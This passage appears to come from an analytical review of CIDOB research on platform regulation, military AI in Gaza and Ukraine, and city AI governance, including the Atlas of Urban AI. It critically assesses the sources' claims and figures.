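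The 2022 article makes the DSA sound safer for free expression than it is, because Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler write that platforms need to remove illegal content only when a judge orders it. But a platform that knows about illegal content, for instance from a user's report, can become liable if it leaves the content up. Companies therefore still make many of the decisions that worry the critics.

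The 2024 data also show a weakness in the rights-based approach. Rules against fake accounts do not apply to a candidate who lies under his own name, and most of the false items in the sample had an identifiable source. Colomina acknowledges in her 2024 chapter that some politicians and traditional media can spread false stories more effectively than some of the outlets that lawmakers target. She also points to a very high risk from concentrated media ownership, particularly in Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Malta, Poland, Romania and Slovenia. In those countries, independent journalism may do more against disinformation than another rule for platforms.

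### Drones and the $30 billion forecast

In CIDOB's outlook for 2026, Colomina and the research team describe two main military uses of AI, in drones and in software that identifies targets and supports decisions, sometimes without a person involved. The team cites an estimate that China controls around 80% of the world drone market, and reports that the Pentagon plans to develop and buy 200,000 drones by 2027. The EU hopes its own system for deploying drones and countering hostile ones will start working by the end of 2026.

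The outlook tends to treat the wider use of drones as evidence of more autonomy. It describes drones as "capable of launching an attack independently", then gives examples from Haiti, Colombia and Myanmar without saying whether AI chose any of the targets. Cheap drones with human pilots can also transform a war, but they raise different legal and moral problems from weapons that select their own targets.

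The outlook's projection of $30 billion in military spending on AI by 2028, which came from EuroDev, is hard to interpret because the outlook does not define AI spending or specify whether the sum is annual. The definition could make a large difference, because the US Army's programme for augmented-reality headsets alone had a budget of $22 billion, according to an article in CIDOB's yearbook, and an analyst could plausibly count all, some or none of that as AI.

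Arms companies earned $679 billion in 2024, according to SIPRI. If the $30 billion is an annual figure, it equals a little over 4% of that, which is a plausible order of magnitude. It should not serve as a measurement or a baseline for judging growth.

### Speed and judgement in Gaza

The most detailed account of AI targeting in CIDOB's publications is about Gaza. It comes from two outside authors in the 2026 yearbook's section on the future of war: Roberto J. González, an anthropologist at San José State University in California, and Aymeric Vo Quang, a doctoral student in Paris. Both rely on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers published by *+972 Magazine*.

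According to those officers, a program called Habsora increased the number of targets the army could identify from about 50 a year to 100 a day. Another program, Lavender, marked up to 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas. At its supposed error rate of 10%, it would have wrongly marked up to 3,700 of them. One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and added almost nothing as a human.

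Vo Quang and González agree on most of this, but their accounts are not independent because both draw on the same investigation. Neither program was an autonomous weapon, since people approved the strikes. But if the testimony is accurate, the popular safeguard of keeping a person "in the loop" offers little protection when that person has 20 seconds and no real chance to question the software.

Vo Quang also argues that AI can slow decisions down. He cites a Carnegie study of how the US government might handle a crisis such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Officials would have more data to assess from AI systems and would also have to work out whether China was using AI, perhaps to spread deepfakes.

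This is compatible with what happened in Gaza. An officer who approves names from a list saves time by checking less, while a government trying to guess a rival's intentions may have more to argue about when it gets more information. The combination could be dangerous because deterrence depends on having time to send warnings and back down. Vo Quang fears that an automated system could respond to a supposed threat before political leaders understand what is happening.

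### Technology companies in Ukraine

Colomina and the research team argue that the relationship between armies and their suppliers has changed. Large defence technology companies keep exclusive control of data systems crucial to military operations, so they become part of wartime decision-making. Their example is Palantir, an American data company they describe as "embedded in Ukraine's war economy". González adds that Palantir supplies the Pentagon with software for surveillance and identifying targets, and that Ukrainian forces use one of the company's products.

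AI may make armies more dependent on their suppliers than earlier weapons did. An army that buys a howitzer can keep firing it after a dispute with the manufacturer, at least until it needs spare parts. Software that combines drone and satellite images and suggests where to strike needs constant updates, often from the company that wrote it. The commander still gives the order, but the supplier's engineers influence what the commander sees, and changing suppliers during a war would be very difficult.

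The outlook omits details that determine how much power this gives Palantir, such as who owns the data, whether Ukrainian engineers could run the system alone, and whether the company may suspend it. CIDOB's publications make a good case that Ukraine depends on technology companies, but they do not show that the companies control its decisions.

In the yearbook, González cites leaked documents indicating that Microsoft's AI and cloud services were crucial to the Israeli army during the heaviest bombing of Gaza. He also mentions a $1.2 billion contract with Amazon and Google for similar services.

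González is most worried about the companies' investors. He argues that venture capital funds need high returns, so start-ups rush out weapons that may be unreliable, and the whole industry gains a financial interest in future wars. His argument about haste is stronger than the one about financial interest, because traditional arms manufacturers also profit from war and, he says, still receive a large share of the Pentagon's $886 billion budget. In Ukraine, demand for these systems grew because Russia invaded.

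### Law, treaties and European defence

The outlook's team warns that an "absence of international rules, regulations and standards" is opening the way to unchecked competition in weapons. This is too sweeping, because humanitarian law, human rights law and rules on defective products already apply to military AI, as Ximena Molinero Martínez, a recent master's graduate, points out in the yearbook.

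Molinero thinks the real gap is in deciding who is responsible when a system kills the wrong person. It could be the commander, the soldier who approved the strike, the programmer or the state. The soldier may not know that biased training data affected the choice of target, and the programmer may never have heard of the operation. She wants clear ways to hold named political and military officials to account, so that the blame does not fall on one engineer.

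The team is right that states have not agreed on new binding rules. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emerging technologies and the laws of war* confirms that no binding international legislation covers AI in warfare, and that the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. Governments are discussing the issue, however, and some 85 delegations attended the third summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña in February 2026, according to the Spanish Ministry of Defence (2026), which co-organised it. The summit aimed to identify principles for keeping the technology under human control, which would fall far short of a treaty with inspections. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, another contributor to the yearbook, sees few signs that the powers with advanced AI programmes want international bodies to investigate them. He suspects that it may take a major crisis to change their minds.

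Europe also has to decide how far to go in building such weapons itself. Marc López Plana, editor of the online magazine *Agenda Pública*, attended CIDOB's "War and Peace" seminar in April 2026. In *The European Union's 'Churchill moment'* (2026), he wrote that with American protection ending, Europe must choose between giving up its "strategic innocence" and becoming irrelevant.

Rafael Martínez, a senior research associate at CIDOB, points out that the EU treaties provide for a common defence but not for a permanent European army, and that member states disagree about which threats matter most. He expects national forces to come gradually and partially under European command and funding. Until that happens, a shared drone defence will require 27 governments to agree in advance on what its software may shoot down without human approval.

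## AI in city government

CIDOB's Global Cities Programme studies urban AI, the use of AI systems to run a city or deliver its services. A council may use AI to time traffic lights, answer questions about rubbish collection or help decide who gets a social service, and residents deal with the results directly. Like the middle powers that other CIDOB researchers write about, cities depend on technology that others make and laws that others mostly write, but they still want some say over both.

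### Why cities try to set rules

*Artificial Intelligence and Cities* (Galceran-Vercher, 2023) makes the programme's main argument, that a gap in AI regulation had allowed cities to become "indispensable normative actors", even though protecting residents' rights called for measures well beyond a local government's power to legislate. The United States, China and the EU regulate AI according to different ideas, no global framework connects them, and national governments have been slow to act. When the paper was written, the United States had no national AI law and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, while most of the experimenting was happening in cities.

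She uses "normative" as scholars of international relations do, for whom a norm is a shared expectation about proper behaviour, not necessarily a legal rule. A city can therefore set a norm without binding anyone, as long as others copy what it does. This makes her claim easier to defend but harder to test, since testing it would require evidence that others changed their behaviour because of the city.

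Some of her examples are binding laws. New York required bias audits for automated hiring systems used in the city after April 2023. Boston, Minneapolis, San Francisco, Oakland and Portland banned their own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. These cities are all American, while her European examples are strategies, registers and contract terms. This suggests that a city's role depends heavily on how much lawmaking power its country gives it.

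Cities also act together. Barcelona, Amsterdam and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in 2018 to share ways of protecting people's rights online and in public services, and it had about 50 members by 2023. Eurocities, a network of more than 200 European cities, submitted amendments to the AI Act and wrote to the members of the European Parliament responsible for it. The cities wanted a complete ban on mass collection of biometric data in public spaces until someone could verify that it respected human rights. Galceran-Vercher documents the lobbying but not its results, because the negotiations were still under way when she wrote.

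She acknowledges two weaknesses. About 90% of the coalition's cities were in Europe or the United States, and she doubts that their approach would inspire cities under authoritarian governments. Local commitments can also lapse. New York published an AI strategy in October 2021, but a year later a new administration's technology plan did not mention AI governance, and the city returned to it only in 2023, with an action plan.

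### What a council can do

Most cities lack the money and staff to build AI systems, so they buy them, and the purchase contract becomes one of their main sources of influence. A procurement clause can require the supplier, for example, to explain how a system works or to show that it does not discriminate. Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York have all drafted such clauses. They need no new law, but they achieve little unless the city can check whether the supplier complies.

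A public algorithm register is a website where a city lists the algorithmic systems it uses, what they are for, and what data they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki announced theirs in 2020, and seven more European cities later joined them to agree on what a register should contain. Residents can use a register to find out that a system exists and to report problems, but a listing isn't evidence that the system works well.

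Human oversight means that a person makes the final decision, and ideally that those affected can object. But a caseworker with a long queue and no way to question the software may approve whatever it suggests. Human oversight of the Israeli army's target lists has the same weakness.

In *Conclusions. Policy Mechanisms, Challenges and Recommendations in Urban AI*, Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D’oleo (2024) sorted policy mechanisms for urban AI into 14 categories and compared their use in Barcelona, Amsterdam, New York, San José, Dubai and Singapore.

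| Instrument | Cities using it, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| AI strategy, ethical principles, open data portal | 6 |
| Guidelines or manuals, advisory or oversight body | 5 |
| Risk assessment, procurement clauses | 4 |
| Public algorithm register, human rights impact assessment, staff training | 3 |
| Audits, procedures for residents to comment or object | 2 |
| Rules on controversial uses of AI | 1 |

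The highest-ranked instruments are mostly statements and documents, while those most likely to expose a failure rank near the bottom. According to Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo, experts and civil servants agree that audits are among the most important safeguards, but private suppliers restrict access to their systems and councils lack people who could examine them. The researchers warn that their sample of six cities is small and that most of their evidence comes from the United States and Europe.

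The AI Act will make some of this work compulsory. In a CIDOB briefing (2024), Galceran-Vercher explained that councils must classify the systems they use, make sure that new purchases comply, and assess how high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. High-risk systems include some that judge whether a person qualifies for a social service. She doubted that councils had the skills, citing UN-Habitat's *Global Assessment of Responsible AI in Cities* (2024), which found that more than 55% of civil servants on AI projects in a sample of 122 cities lacked the necessary knowledge and experience.

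Although she advocates for digital rights, she argues that very demanding rules could lead to widespread non-compliance and that councils may sometimes have to accept reasonable risks. She would prefer regulators to enforce existing law and give local governments practical help. The delay under the digital omnibus gives councils more time to prepare but does not address their shortage of skilled staff.

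### The observatory and its six principles

GOUAI, the observatory that CIDOB leads with Barcelona, Amsterdam and London, began in summer 2021 as a project of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights. UN-Habitat supports it and took part in its first working session. GOUAI aims to define basic ethical principles for urban AI, collect examples of cities applying them, and share those examples with other cities. Its original plan also included a report on facial recognition in public spaces, according to Barcelona City Council's *Presentation of the Global Observatory on Artificial Intelligence*.

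In a 2021 CIDOB briefing, Andrea G. Rodríguez, then a researcher there, explained how GOUAI chose its principles. She reviewed 19 documents on AI ethics from universities, campaign groups, public bodies and companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found 19 different principles. The six most common became GOUAI's "minimal ethical standards" after a discussion with the cities' representatives. GOUAI later turned them into questions that officials can ask before buying or building a system, in the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *Self assessment guide for city procurement and development of Urban AI systems*.

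Counting mentions is a transparent way to build a list, but it measures how popular a principle is among people who write such documents. Human oversight appeared in only nine of the 19 documents and was left off the list, although it may matter more to someone refused a benefit than several principles that were included. CIDOB's briefing also acknowledges that principles can conflict. For example, a city may need protected personal data to find out whether an algorithm treats minorities fairly.

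### How a project enters the Atlas

GOUAI's main product is the Atlas of Urban AI. It covered 106 initiatives from 36 cities at its launch in July 2022 (Wray, 2022, *Atlas maps how cities around the world are using AI*) and more than 200 from 70 cities by February 2024. Each entry describes the initiative and gives its sector, the ethical principles involved, a contact, and data such as the city's population and GDP per person.

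Cities can submit their own projects through an online survey, but CIDOB's researchers found most of the information themselves. They searched city reports, government websites, technology companies' reports and the trade press, and added a smaller number of interviews and surveys. To qualify, an initiative needs

- an explicit link to GOUAI's ethical principles, of which one is enough
- direct or indirect involvement or support from the city government
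- a clear use in an urban setting
- a documented record of planning, development or use.

London, Ontario, for instance, has a tool that predicts how likely a person is to become chronically homeless. The tool easily meets three of the criteria because the city uses it, its purpose is urban and its existence is documented. It fits best under social services. To assess the ethical criterion, a researcher would look for evidence such as a public explanation of how the tool makes its predictions (transparency), removal of names from the data (privacy) or a rule that staff make the final decision (accountability).

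Any one of these would be enough for inclusion, but none would show how often the tool is wrong. An official in another city wanting to copy it would need to know how many people it missed, whether its mistakes fell more heavily on one group, and whether the people it identified found housing sooner. At the launch, Galceran-Vercher said that most of the projects in operation were working "fairly well", but the criteria for inclusion do not require evidence of performance.

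The Atlas is also a collection of good practice, so it is a poor place to learn from failure. The 2024 analysis of the Atlas sorts projects into planning, implementation and full implementation, with no category for abandoned projects. Rodríguez's briefing describes two systems that municipalities dropped. Norrtälje in Sweden developed a system to identify children at risk but decided not to use it because it might reproduce social prejudices. Nissewaard in the Netherlands stopped using an algorithm to allocate social assistance after an investigation found it unreliable.

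### What the entries show

Galceran-Vercher and Vidal published that analysis in a 2024 briefing for CIDOB. About 80% of the initiatives were in Europe and North America, 10% in Asia, 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1% in the Middle East and North Africa. They give no figure for sub-Saharan Africa. Cities in rich countries often have more money and more freedom to run their own projects, but they also publicise their work better, and many already belonged to the networks through which GOUAI collects information. Galceran-Vercher and Vidal mention all of these reasons, along with language barriers, but the data don't show how much each contributes. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of where cities actually use AI.

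Governance and urban services, a broad category that includes chatbots and internal administration, accounted for 66% of initiatives. Mobility made up 24%, social services and the environment 22% each, infrastructure and planning about 10%, security 9% and the economy 4%. The shares total more than 100% because an initiative can belong to several sectors. The security figure is low partly because the researchers left out controversial applications of facial recognition, which they say many cities use extensively.

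The ethical principles that cities applied differ strikingly from those in the documents that Rodríguez reviewed.

| Principle | Documents naming it, out of 19 | Share of Atlas initiatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 16 | 42% |
| Sustainability | 15 | 6% |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 15 | 40% |
| Transparency and openness | 14 | 67% |
| Privacy protection | 14 | 50% |
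| Accountability | 14 | 33% |

The average initiative is credited with between two and three of the six. CIDOB's briefing suggests that transparency is the most common because it seems easy to apply, since a city can often satisfy it by telling the public that it uses a system. The method probably also inflates the figure for transparency, because researchers who rely on public sources mostly find projects that cities have been open about. Almost everyone who writes principles endorses sustainability, but few cities apply it, and it appears mainly in strategies rather than projects. Even in projects meant to help the environment, cities pay little attention to the energy and materials that AI itself consumes.

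CIDOB's briefing classes 66% of initiatives in the Atlas as fully implemented, 17% as in progress and 17% as planned, and concludes that many cities have moved beyond pilot projects. But these percentages add up to 100 without the 28% of initiatives whose stage was unknown, so only about 48% of all initiatives are confirmed as fully implemented. The briefing also describes the growth of urban AI as exponential because 64% of initiatives began between 2017 and 2023. This is weak evidence, since a search that started in 2021 was likely to find recent projects more easily than old ones.

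The most useful finding is that only 11% of the cities had an AI strategy or action plan, and 21% had local policies or regulations to oversee AI. Because the database favours ethical projects, the shares among all cities using AI are probably even lower. National and European law on data protection and discrimination still applies to cities without their own policy.

Galceran-Vercher and Vidal acknowledge several limits to their research. City officials rarely answered requests for information, and even willing ones struggled to get it from colleagues. Many cities do not advertise their projects or explain the ethical side of them, so some good examples were left out. The selection may therefore include less careful cities with good publicity while missing more careful ones.

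### Generative AI, energy and the Atlas's readers

The 2024 briefing already mentions generative AI, including an assistant for Singapore's civil servants, the Tokyo government's use of ChatGPT, and guidelines in Boston and Seattle. Generative AI is hard to record in a database of projects because an official who drafts letters with a general chatbot may leave no public trace, whereas a homelessness tool has a name, a budget and a department in charge. As such assistants become routine, the Atlas will probably miss a growing share of what councils do with AI, and staff guidelines may be a better source than any list of projects.

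CIDOB's more recent work on cities addresses the neglected principle of sustainability. In November 2025, CIDOB (2025) described as a paradox that cities use AI to save resources and monitor environmental problems while the technology itself needs large amounts of electricity and materials. Galceran-Vercher moderated a panel on the subject at that year's Smart City Expo in Barcelona, with speakers from UNESCO, the French environment ministry and elsewhere, according to CIDOB's *The AI Environmental Footprint*.

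The Atlas has reached some of its intended readers. CIDOB presented the first report on it at an earlier Smart City Expo event, with support from the Carnegie Endowment's California office, and Aix-Marseille University lists it on its *Urban AI Atlas* page as a guide for public decision-makers. Better evidence of influence would be a council rewriting a contract or cancelling a purchase after consulting it.

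### Barcelona as funder, partner and subject

Barcelona's city council contributed €358,020 to CIDOB as a trustee in 2024. It also gives a separate grant for research on cities to the Global Cities Programme, which runs GOUAI. That grant was slightly smaller in 2024 than the €220,770 that CIDOB (2024) recorded for 2023. The council also has a political interest in the observatory. Its 2021 notice *Barcelona, London and Amsterdam create the Global Observatory of Artificial Intelligence* lists the creation of GOUAI among the measures in the council's algorithms strategy, alongside promoting Barcelona abroad as a model of "technological humanism".

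CIDOB studies Barcelona's AI policy, and the city pays for this research and counts it as part of that policy. Nothing in the published work indicates that the council has changed a finding, and the conclusions about audits, sustainability and missing strategies are unflattering to cities in general. Criticism of Barcelona in particular would be a stronger sign of independence. In her 2023 Note, Galceran-Vercher listed the city's plan for a public algorithm register among the measures that stood out in its strategy. The two 2024 briefings give Amsterdam, Helsinki, Nantes, Lyon and San José as examples of places with registers, but neither includes Barcelona among them or explains what had become of its plan.
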